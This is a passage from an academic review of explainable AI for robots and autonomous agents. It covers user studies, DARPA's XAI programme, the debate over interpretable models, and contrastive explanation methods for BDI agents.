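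Kopecka and Such's way of counting probably exaggerates how much of a mind people imagined the robots had. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire and "The fridge was empty" as a perception, although neither sentence mentions a mental state. Someone could say the first about an automatic watering system. They interpret these sentences as signs that people unconsciously credit the robot with a mind, but people may simply have been giving the purpose of a household chore.

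The effect of appearance is also small: human likeness had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of explanations that implied mental capacities. Only one robot represented each level of likeness, so another difference between the three robots could explain the correlation. The stronger finding is that the answers had much in common across the robots, with people expecting even a wheeled machine with a gripper to talk about goals and circumstances.

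Only two of the 1,800 explanations mentioned an alternative action, such as hanging up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer. This doesn't refute Miller, because an alternative can shape an answer without being mentioned. The study also asked only why the robot had done something, without expressing surprise or suggesting what else it might have done. Kopecka and Such also point out that they asked what people expected, which may differ from what people would prefer or find useful.

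### Questions people put to robots

Researchers have paid less attention to whether "why" is the question people most want to ask. In 2024, Lennart Wachowiak and his colleagues classified the situations in which people demand an explanation from a robot. These often involve something unexpected or a breakdown in the interaction, such as an error, uncertainty or a poor way of doing the task.

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos of robots doing housework and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The videos came from public demonstrations and averaged about 35 seconds. For each scene, participants wrote two questions about what they had seen and two more that such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated how important each question was to them.

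The researchers collected 1,893 questions and sorted them into 12 categories. The largest categories were details of how the robot carried out the task (21.4 per cent), what it could do (12.6 per cent) and how well it had performed (10.7 per cent). Participants gave the highest importance ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct. Why-questions, on which most research in explainable robotics concentrates, ranked second from last.

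That is a useful corrective, but the scenes probably influenced the result. In most of them the robot worked as intended, although a few of the written reports included failures such as a broken plate. Someone who watches a robot successfully pack a lunchbox has little reason to ask why. The participants were also imagining what they might want from such a robot at home, where they would naturally worry about what could go wrong. "Why" might well rank near the top among questions from people whose robot had just surprised them, like the Atacama scientists.

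People who considered themselves novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room, while more experienced users asked more about how it made decisions and how it would handle difficulties. A robot that could explain its decisions but not list what it had cleaned would therefore leave many of its owners' questions unanswered.

A language model can now answer any of these questions fluently, but Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that it may make up an answer based on what people usually say in such cases if it lacks the robot's log and information about its actual abilities.

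### Reasons people invent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their own choices and, when asked for a reason, give one that seems plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. No one gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

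The main objection to using human explanation as a model for machines is that people's explanations of their own behaviour may be partly invented, so a program that copies them may learn to produce persuasive falsehoods. Malle's theory does not answer this objection, because it describes how people explain behaviour, not whether their explanations are accurate. Miller acknowledges this when he writes that folk psychology "describes how we think we think".

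The hospital robot's false message shows that an explanation can agree with all four of Miller's findings and still be wrong. "The main corridor was crowded" answers the question of why the robot took the long route instead of the short one. It gives a single, slightly abnormal cause, refers to something the nurse can see, and contains no statistics.

Parts of Miller's survey make the danger worse. He suggests that if the aim is to win a person's trust, "a less likely explanation that is more convincing" may be better than a more likely one. He recognises that the system's goal would then differ from that of the person, who wants to understand the decision. But the nurse cannot tell which of the two goals the explanation on the screen is meant to serve.

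Miller gives a better answer elsewhere, where he treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Grice's first maxim is likewise not to say what you believe to be false. On this view, the four findings help a designer choose among causes already known to be true. A machine also has an advantage over the shoppers, because its designers can make it record its decisions as it makes them. Miller even assumes that an agent explaining its own decision will be certain of the causes.

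That holds for a planner with a good log, but it is much less safe to assume of the separate model he proposes to run alongside the decision-making program. That model would exist only to produce explanations, and he says it may only approximate the program. Where the approximation fails, the model can give a reason that had no part in the decision, as the shoppers did. Designers can use the social sciences to choose and word an explanation, but they have to get its content from the record and test it against the program's behaviour.

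### Evidence instead of a recommendation

An explanation can be true and still be of little use to the person who receives it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision he thinks is right and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

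Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, an adviser who makes a recommendation and defends it. Some people then follow the recommendation when it is wrong, and others ignore it when it is right. Explanations often fail to help because people pay little attention to them. Miller now sees contrastive explanation, which he emphasised in 2017, as part of the problem when a system uses it to defend a recommendation, because it gives only the evidence for the machine's choice and against the alternatives.

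Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. His example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system narrows these to three without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other two in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin images.

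Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. They measured evidence by comparing how probable a feature x is if a hypothesis h is true with how probable it is if h is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20 per cent of other houses. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm about 1.1, so good construction supports the hypothesis that a house is expensive. If 10 per cent of expensive houses and 40 per cent of others lack air conditioning, the ratio is 0.25 and the logarithm about –1.4, so its absence counts against the hypothesis. The program assumes that the features are independent and adds the logarithms, which gives a slightly negative total for a very well-built house without air conditioning.

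In the experiment, 302 participants judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them.

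| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score combines accuracy with confidence, so it penalises people for being sure of a wrong answer. People who saw evidence on all three prices scored best, by a modest but statistically significant margin. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

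The advantage of showing evidence depends partly on how often the program was wrong. Seeing evidence on every price, instead of a prediction, reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates stayed the same with a more accurate program, people would make fewer mistakes with the prediction than with the evidence when the program was wrong in less than about a quarter of cases. Le and colleagues do not test this, and people might well treat a more reliable program differently.

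Evidence can also mislead people. In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the actual price was high. The program's calculation was wrong about this house, even if the display showed it accurately.

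Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier to use. Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. It would suit a commander reviewing a robot's plan before a mission better than a passenger in a moving car.

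The proposal is about decisions a person has yet to make, whereas people usually question an autonomous agent after it has acted. But Miller points out that users of such systems also form hypotheses about the machine itself. The Atacama scientists had several about the missing follow-up images. A system of this kind could have given them the evidence for and against each, so they would not have had to accept the rover's own explanation or an engineer's.

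## What surveys of explainable agents found

Miller complained in 2017 that AI researchers designed explanations by intuition. A review by Anjomshoae and colleagues largely supports his complaint for robots and agents. Of the 62 papers on explainable agency they examined, 39 drew on no theory of how people explain things.

Their review is systematic, which means that they set their search terms and selection rules in advance so that others could repeat the work. They searched two publishers' libraries, the journal site ScienceDirect and Google Scholar, and collected 303 papers. They then read the abstracts and texts and kept the papers that met certain conditions, of which these mattered most:

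- The paper appeared between 2008 and 2018.
- It contributed something of its own, such as a model, an architecture or a working system. Surveys did not count.
- It dealt with agents or robots that pursue goals, including those that use machine learning to update their knowledge. Methods for explaining a single output of a trained model did not count.
- The agent communicated its explanation deliberately, for instance through a message, an image or coloured lights.

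These rules left out some relevant work. The reviewers excluded robots that avoid having to explain themselves by choosing plans people would expect, because these robots don't communicate anything explicitly. They also excluded the Atacama field study, which appeared a year too early. The review therefore mainly covers systems built to give explanations.

Nearly half of the 62 papers were published in 2017 and 2018. No more than six appeared in any year before 2016, but the number rose to 7 in 2016, 12 in 2017 and 18 in 2018. The most common settings were tasks that a robot shared with people (29 per cent), robot navigation (20 per cent) and games (17 per cent).

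### Seven reasons for explanation

Anjomshoae and colleagues also listed the papers by the reasons that researchers gave for wanting explanations. Some papers appear under several reasons. Counting each paper once under each reason gives these totals:

| Reason | Papers | Intended effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 28 | Users see how the system works inside |
| Trust | 22 | Users have more confidence in the system |
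| Collaboration | 16 | People and machines work together more efficiently |
| Communicating intent | 12 | People know the robot's goals and intentions |
| Control | 8 | People can decide how much autonomy to give the agent |
| Education | 4 | Users learn something, such as how to manage a fire |
| Debugging | 3 | Users find out about defects in the system |

Researchers can test several of these claims without asking people how they feel about the robot. They can time a team's work or count the defects people find. If an explanation communicates a robot's intent, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the robot's next move.

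Trust is a more awkward aim, because people can trust a machine too much. Of the 62 papers, 39 give trust, transparency or both as a reason, and half of the papers that give trust also give transparency. The reviewers think the two are linked, since users who understand how a system reasons become more confident in it. But understanding can also reduce confidence. If the Atacama scientists had known that sunlight under the rover interfered with its follow-up mechanism, they would have had good reason to rely on the mechanism less in those conditions.

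### Weaknesses in the research

Thirty-two per cent of the papers did not evaluate their explanations, 59 per cent reported a user study, often in a fairly simple scenario, and the remaining 9 per cent used a computed measure. The user studies assessed how useful and natural the explanations were. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such judgements cannot show that an explanation is faithful.

The reviewers classed the explanations in 36 papers as drawing on the agent's reasoning behind a decision, and those in only four as "post-hoc", meaning that they did not necessarily trace that reasoning. This is encouraging, but it describes how researchers designed their systems, and a program can draw on an agent's reasoning and still report it wrongly.

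Only 16 per cent of the papers described agents that adapted their explanations to the user, for example by taking the person's age into account. About half described agents that adapted them to the situation. People normally choose an explanation to suit what the listener already knows, so most of these agents lacked a basic part of ordinary explanation.

Folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, was the most common theory among the 23 papers that used one. The review gives its share as 30 per cent in the text and 32 per cent in a chart, either of which would be about seven papers.

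At least two reviewers also graded each paper. They rated the motivation as good in 40 papers, but the results in only 12 and the discussion of limitations in only nine.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that the growth in papers might reflect general interest in explainable AI and the European Union's data protection law. Much of that interest came from a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective research teams that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The programme's two problem areas were autonomy and data analysis.

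In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the intended user in each area. The data analysis user is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a program's recommendations to pursue. The autonomy user directs vehicles or drones on a series of missions. After each one, she reviews the machine's explanation of its behaviour and decides which tasks to give it next. The armed forces wanted more systems of this kind, but the machine learning methods that performed best seemed to be the hardest to explain.

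Work began in May 2017. One team studied the psychology of explanation, which led to Hoffman's work on measuring satisfaction and mental models. Eleven other teams built systems. Three worked only on autonomy, five only on data analysis and three on both. The Palo Alto Research Center's team, for example, worked on a simulated drone. The team's display traced the drone's flight on a map and divided the route into segments that the system could explain. Other tools let users examine what the drone could do and predict how it would perform on a mission.

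The evaluation plan was more careful than most of the studies in the 2019 review. Each team would compare four groups: people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people who used an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Comparisons with partial explanations would show which features helped, and comparisons with the ordinary system would show whether explainability had reduced performance. The plan also called for measuring "appropriate trust", a user's ability to know when to rely on the system and when not to.

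The programme can't account for all the growth in the field, because the rise had started by 2016, before the teams began work. The teams then had at most eight months to influence the count for 2017. They could have contributed more to the 18 papers of 2018, and the announcement may have encouraged other researchers earlier. Researchers in the United States produced 33 of the papers in the review, more than those in all the European countries combined, which is consistent with the programme having had some influence. But the reviewers did not examine who had paid for the work.

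*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the programme's successes and failures as it ended. The psychology team had been asked for a computational model of explanation but produced only descriptive ones. The organisers had also planned to test the teams on common problems, but decided that exploring a wider range would be more valuable. This makes it harder to say which method worked best.

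About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, lists the main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Turek gives no figures for the size of these effects.

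Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), whose team had worked on both problem areas, drew gloomier lessons in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They concluded that explanations had to be closely tailored to their situation. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems and often held on to them. An explanation may therefore have to correct a user's existing belief, which is harder than filling a gap in her knowledge.

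### Later reviews

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) found that research had spread since 2016 from shared tasks, navigation and healthcare to many other applications. It groups agents by how they decide what to do. A deliberative agent plans ahead using a model of the world, a reactive agent responds directly to its surroundings one action at a time, and a hybrid does both. This affects what an agent can explain, since a purely reactive agent has no plan to report.

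Sado and colleagues also cite an experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal on how well explanations help people predict what a system will do. The explanations that people considered good did not necessarily help. This casts doubt on the many user studies in the 2019 review that relied on people's opinions of the explanations.

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) focuses mainly on adapting explanations to the user. In its example, a man asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If he believes there is a drink in the refrigerator, he needs to hear that his brother drank it that morning. If he is wondering how a drink from the pantry can be cold, he needs to hear that the robot will add ice. The robot has to estimate what he is thinking to choose between these answers. Sakai and Nagai found plenty of research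 on what a robot should tell people, but almost none on tone or style of interaction.

Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, selected papers more strictly. Their first search returned 803 results. They reduced these to 129 by limiting date, language and publication type, then added eight papers they had chosen beforehand. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they scored the remaining 29 papers on ten questions about quality and kept 22.

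Only half of those 22 papers included a method for evaluating the explanations, even though the selection should have favoured papers that did, since one of the ten questions was whether a paper had such a method. Eighteen of the 22 tested their systems only in simulation. Four produced contrastive explanations, although Miller had argued for them years earlier. Three compared the robot's model of the world or the task with an estimate of the user's model, as Sakai and Nagai recommend.

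These figures don't show whether the field has improved since 2019, because the two reviews counted different things. They also chose very different papers. Both reviews covered 2015 to 2018, but Anjomshoae and colleagues kept 42 papers from those years, while only one of the 22 papers in the later review dates from then. The later reviewers used different search terms and rejected papers with low scores, including one on explaining planners' decisions that the 2019 review had accepted. They complain that researchers have no agreed concept of explainability, and the small overlap suggests that a survey's results depend heavily on its definitions.

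Weak evaluation is also common outside robotics. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers how explanations affect people who work with agents, notes that very few earlier studies of explainable AI had included human participants. Research on agents may have included them more often than the rest of the field, judging by the 2019 review. But in 2024, research on agents still lacked a standard way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

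### Explanations and misplaced trust

Studies that seem to show that explanations help can be misleading if the machine is better at the task than the person. Suppose a program gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a person working alone does so 70 per cent of the time. Any explanation that persuades her to accept all its advice will raise her score to 90 per cent, even if it teaches her nothing. If both are right 80 per cent of the time, accepting all the advice will not raise her score, and she can do better only by recognising which recommendations are wrong.

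Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as people on three sets of problems. Participants benefited from its help, but explanations did not increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

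Even an accurate explanation of why a program reached a wrong answer can be persuasive, especially if the listener takes the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Other experiments show that explanations can reduce this problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reported five studies in which 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues, who ran the studies, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. This fits Turek's finding that explanations help only when the task is difficult enough.

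A DARPA team at Oregon State University gave people a structured procedure, modelled on the reviews soldiers hold after an operation, for assessing an AI. Participants who followed it found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning than those who didn't, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. This suggests that how people use an explanation matters as well as what it contains.

These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. An explanation helps people when they use it to check the machine, but it can mislead them if they take it as a reason not to check. Much of the evidence comes from single recommendations, and an autonomous agent's behaviour usually takes longer to verify. The Atacama scientists spent nearly a day investigating one glowing image. If people check only when it is easy, they will probably often leave a plausible explanation of a long mission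 unchallenged.

A study has not shown that a robot's explanation helped users if it reports only that they trusted the robot more afterwards.

### Readable models and tested accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that important decisions should rest on models simple enough for people to understand directly, rather than on complex models that need a separate explanation. She pointed out that a simple model built to explain a complex one must differ from it in some cases, since otherwise nobody would need the complex one, and that in those cases the explanation is wrong.

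Rudin also denied that using a readable model usually means giving up accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or criminal record. DARPA had illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph that showed the most accurate methods as the least explainable. Rudin objected that the graph did not come from data, and Gunning and Aha themselves call it "notional". Turek reports a later result from the programme that did not fit the graph. A technique originally developed for explanation raised an image classifier's accuracy on types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. But that classifier was still a complex neural network, so the result does not show that a readable model could have replaced it.

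Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, similarly rejects plausible stories constructed after the event as explanations and wants agents to make decisions in ways that people can follow. He writes that opaque policies (rules for choosing actions) learned from large amounts of data "will not suffice".

One reply is that people may be able to read a system without understanding it. Gunning and Aha recall that early AI programs reasoned with symbols and could list every step, but that summaries of these steps did not explain enough to users. They add that such programs were too brittle to cope with the real world. Rudin's case is strongest for decisions that depend on a short list of known facts, and weaker for a robot that has to interpret camera images, because a readable system that works as well may not exist.

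In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questioned the demand for explanation. He observed that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, as they did for many years with aspirin. He argued that it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate system because it provides explanations, and that rigorous testing matters more.

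London's argument somewhat weakens the claim that explanations are necessary for trust. An operator who wants to know when to rely on a drone might learn more from a table of its successes and failures in different weather than from its explanation of one flight. But test results apply only to conditions similar to those tested. Druce and colleagues found that many learned agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle, and a mobile robot is likely to meet conditions that nobody has tested. A commander also cannot learn from a robot's good record why it abandoned her high-priority goal on this occasion.

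### Justifying actions by social norms

The commander also wants to know whether the robot was right to abandon the goal. Langley illustrates this kind of question with a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The man speeds, runs red lights and even drives along a pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that saving his friend's life mattered more than obeying traffic laws. He explains his behaviour almost entirely in terms of social norms, including the ones he broke.

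Langley calls the ability to follow such norms as far as possible "normative agency". Norms include laws, military orders, customs and moral principles. An agent has "justified agency" if it follows society's norms and also explains its actions in terms of them. He suggests that it could do so in much the same way as it handles its goals:

1. The agent stores norms as rules about actions, such as stopping at red lights, or as values attached to outcomes, such as a passenger's survival. Their importance can vary with the situation.
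2. While planning, it compares its options against both its goals and these norms, and decides which norm should give way if they conflict.
3. It includes any such conflict, and the reason for its choice, in the record from which it answers questions.

Langley hypothesises that if norms work like goals, an agent that can explain itself and follow norms should be able to justify its actions without additional mechanisms. He acknowledges that norms may need richer explanations than goals do. He proposes testing the hypothesis in a simulator of city driving. Researchers would add the two abilities to an agent separately, then combine them and see whether it could give acceptable justifications.

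The proposal does not say who decides how much each norm should count. People who agree on the facts of the drive to hospital may still disagree about whether driving on the pavement was acceptable, and an agent can only report the priorities it was given or learned. Its report would at least let people see those priorities and object to them.

A justification can also be convincing without being the reason the agent acted. Suppose a car carrying a sick passenger runs a red light because its camera missed the signal. The statement that the passenger needed urgent treatment would be true, and most people would probably accept it as a justification. To distinguish this car from one that ran the light deliberately, an investigator would need a record from before the junction showing whether the car had detected the red light and weighed it against the passenger's life.

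## Agents with explicit goals, from training simulators to contrastive answers

Some of the first agents that had to explain a whole mission flew simulated fighter planes. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that Johnson added to an artificial pilot called TacAir-Soar. In a typical mission, the artificial pilot patrols an area and detects an unknown aircraft on its radar. Once a surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, the pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes the patrol. After such a mission, a human pilot would attend a debriefing, describe the engagement and justify his decisions, including his judgement that the other aircraft was a threat.

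The armed forces can use simulated pilots for training and for evaluating tactics and weapons only if the pilots behave as humans would. Johnson points out that this is hard to check by watching them, because their actions depend on how they assess the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. A simulated pilot that explained its actions could also teach trainees how experts behave in different situations.

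### Replaying a decision with a fact removed

A user of Debrief asks for a summary of the mission, then selects a statement from it and a type of question. If she asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief lists the facts that led to the decision, including that the pilot had chosen a path for the interception and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. It also gives an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances, flying towards the other aircraft. She can then ask why the rules allowed an attack. Debrief's answer is that the pilot had identified the aircraft electronically and classed it as hostile, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

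TacAir-Soar makes its decisions by applying rules, which it does more than 6,000 times in a typical run. A list of all these steps would contain a great deal about the program's internal workings and little about air combat. Debrief records much less. It stores the decisions that a programmer has marked as worth explaining, and whatever has changed in the pilot's memory since the last one. To explain a decision, it then works as follows:

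1. It reconstructs the contents of the pilot's memory at the time.
2. It disconnects the pilot from the simulator and runs the decision again, to confirm that the pilot makes the same choice.
3. It removes one item from memory and repeats the run. If the pilot now chooses differently, the item mattered.
4. It does the same with the other items, and with the details of any item that mattered.

Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven such runs. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and the other five identified which facts about it mattered. Debrief stores the results, so it can explain similar decisions later with fewer runs.

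Nearly the same procedure would show that the hospital robot's message was false. Debrief uses this procedure to find the explanation in the first place, and runs its experiments on the program that made the decision rather than on an approximation of it.

The method can still miss causes. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may fail to detect that the pilot acted because something was absent, unless the programmers have represented the absence explicitly with a value such as "unknown". Removing one fact at a time can also fail when either of two facts would have been enough to prompt the action. For example, if two surveillance planes had both reported a hostile aircraft, deleting either report alone would not change the pilot's action, so the explanation might omit both.

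Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief while Johnson was developing it. They found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the artificial pilot's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They also often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added the questions about beliefs. He gives no figures from these trials, and the system covered only fights against one or two aircraft.

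### Five questions about a platoon

Trainees who command simulated soldiers may not be able to tell whether a failure was their own fault. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player, a captain in charge of about 120 soldiers in urban combat, gives orders to platoons, and the program works out what everyone else should do.

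If the captain orders a platoon to clear a building, for example, the program splits the platoon into a squad that secures the perimeter and an assault unit that enters the building. It then assigns squads to floors and smaller teams to rooms, and tells each soldier where to stand. By then, the connection to the captain's order may not be obvious. Van Lent and his co-authors worried that trainees would feel that their orders had no real effect, or would blame the program for the consequences of a bad plan.

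The game logs every shot, every new or altered unit and the assignment and progress of every task. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of entries. Afterwards the trainee and an instructor watch a replay, in which they can click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon:

- What is its mission?
- What is the status of the mission?
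- How is the platoon organised for the task?
- How many soldiers does it have, including killed and wounded?
- How much ammunition is left?

None of these is a why-question, although the answers supply some reasons. A captain who sees a squad waiting outside a building can find out that it is securing the perimeter and that this is the first step in clearing the building, but not why the perimeter has to come first, because the programmers put the order of the steps into the task without the reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues suggest two remedies: adding a justification to every task, which would be laborious, or giving the program the underlying military principles and letting it derive its own plans from them.

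Langley and colleagues later said that both Debrief and this system answered counterfactual questions. Debrief does so in a limited sense, since it reports what the pilot might otherwise have done, but van Lent and colleagues state that their system ran no "what if" simulations.

Early versions of the game also explained what the squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep trainees' attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. Without them, this faulty behaviour was harder for trainees to notice.

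When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60 per cent of the soldiers thought it had high training value and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations, so they do not show whether the five questions helped anybody.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Debrief had to experiment on its pilot because the pilot's reasons were spread across many rules. BDI agents store their reasons in a more accessible form, as explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, illustrate this with a household robot that brings its owner beer. Every plan in the robot's program has three parts: a trigger, which is the event that makes the plan relevant; a context, which lists the beliefs that must hold before the robot can use it; and a body, which lists actions and further goals. Two of the plans have the same trigger, the goal that the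 owner should have a beer:

- If the robot is at the fridge, has no beer yet and believes there is beer in the fridge, it opens the fridge and takes one.
- If the robot is at the fridge and does not believe there is beer in it, it orders more.

When the goal arises, the robot finds the plans with a matching trigger and discards those whose context does not fit its beliefs. It commits to one of the remaining plans and carries it out step by step. Some steps create new goals, and the robot chooses plans for those in the same way.

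According to Malle, people explain intentional actions in similar terms. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues used this similarity in *Why Bad Coffee?* to develop a method for BDI agents to explain their actions through beliefs, desires and valuings. The method answers questions such as "why did you do X?". Miller emphasised that people often have an alternative in mind, so Winikoff (2026) extends the method in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* to answer "why did you do X instead of F?".

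### The goal-plan tree

Both methods represent the agent's program as a goal-plan tree, with the overall goal at the top, smaller goals beneath it and actions at the ends of the branches. Winikoff's example is an agent that has the goal of getting coffee and three ways to do it:

- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Get kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - **Get a staff card** (choose one)
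      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee
  - **Get office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to Ann's office, get a coffee pod, get coffee
  - **Get shop coffee**, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get coffee

Kitchen coffee is free but poor, office coffee is free and decent, and shop coffee is good but expensive.

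Some goals require the agent to complete everything beneath them, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require it to choose one option. The agent may choose freely among the available options, it may have to take the first available one in a fixed sequence, or the conditions may ensure that only one option can ever be available. Both choices in the coffee example are free.

### Six reasons for getting a card

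Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

The algorithm first finds desires by moving up the tree from the action and collecting the goals above it. It skips any goal that only offers a choice, because the option the agent chose is more informative. For example, "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee". The only desire left is to get kitchen coffee.

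The algorithm then collects the beliefs that made the action possible, which are the conditions on the action and on the goals above it. Here, the agent had a card of its own, and a staff card was available. For an action later in a plan, it also includes what earlier actions required, but leaves out anything the agent brought about itself. An explanation of getting coffee at the shop would not mention that the agent was at the shop, because going there was part of the plan.

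Other beliefs explain why some options were unavailable. At each free choice above the action, the algorithm looks for options whose conditions did not hold. Office coffee is one such option, so the algorithm adds the belief that Ann was not in her office.

Finally, it looks for available options that the agent passed over and reports each as a valuing. The agent could have borrowed a colleague's card, so it must have preferred its own. It could have gone to the shop, so it must have preferred kitchen coffee.

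These last two rules change for the other kinds of choice. When the agent must take the first available option, the algorithm reports only why earlier options in the sequence were unavailable. When only one option can be available, it reports nothing about the others, because the chosen option's condition already rules them out. It adds no valuing in either case.

### How a foil shortens the answer

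Now suppose the question is, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Both actions are ways of getting a staff card. That goal is their closest common ancestor, the lowest point in the tree above both. Anything decided higher up would have been the same with either card, so it can't explain the difference. The algorithm therefore keeps only what concerns the choice at that point and the branch the agent took below it.

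| Factor in the full answer | Why the full answer includes it | With a colleague's card as the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to get kitchen coffee | A goal above the action | Removed, because both cards serve it |
| Belief that it had its own card | A condition that held | Kept |
| Belief that a staff card was available | A condition that held | Removed, because it applies to both cards |
| Belief that Ann was not in her office | An option that was unavailable | Removed, because it concerns where to get coffee |
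| Preference for its own card over a colleague's | An option the agent passed over | Kept |
| Preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee | An option the agent passed over | Removed, because it concerns where to get coffee |

The contrastive answer has two factors: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

A foil also allows the explanation to omit what earlier actions in the plan required. Winikoff argues from Grice's maxims of conversation that someone who asks about an action was presumably not surprised by anything before it. This is a reasonable guess, but someone who has only just started paying attention may have missed an earlier step that would have surprised them.

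How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two courses of action divide at the top of the tree. Nothing lies above that point, so Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. The answer would still mention Ann's absence and the colleague's card, although the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee would probably be enough.

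The same thing happens when the user doesn't name a foil. The algorithm then finds every valid foil, which means an action the agent did not take but could have started with instead, and combines the answers:

E(X instead of ?) = the union of E(X instead of F) over all valid foils F

Here E is the set of factors in an explanation. In the coffee example, the valid foils include going to the shop, so the combined answer again contains all six factors. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

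### Explanation length in 1,000 random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations generally are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and was at most five levels deep, with two to five branches below every goal. He based these settings on an existing tree of 22 nodes. For each action in each tree, he compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for every valid foil.

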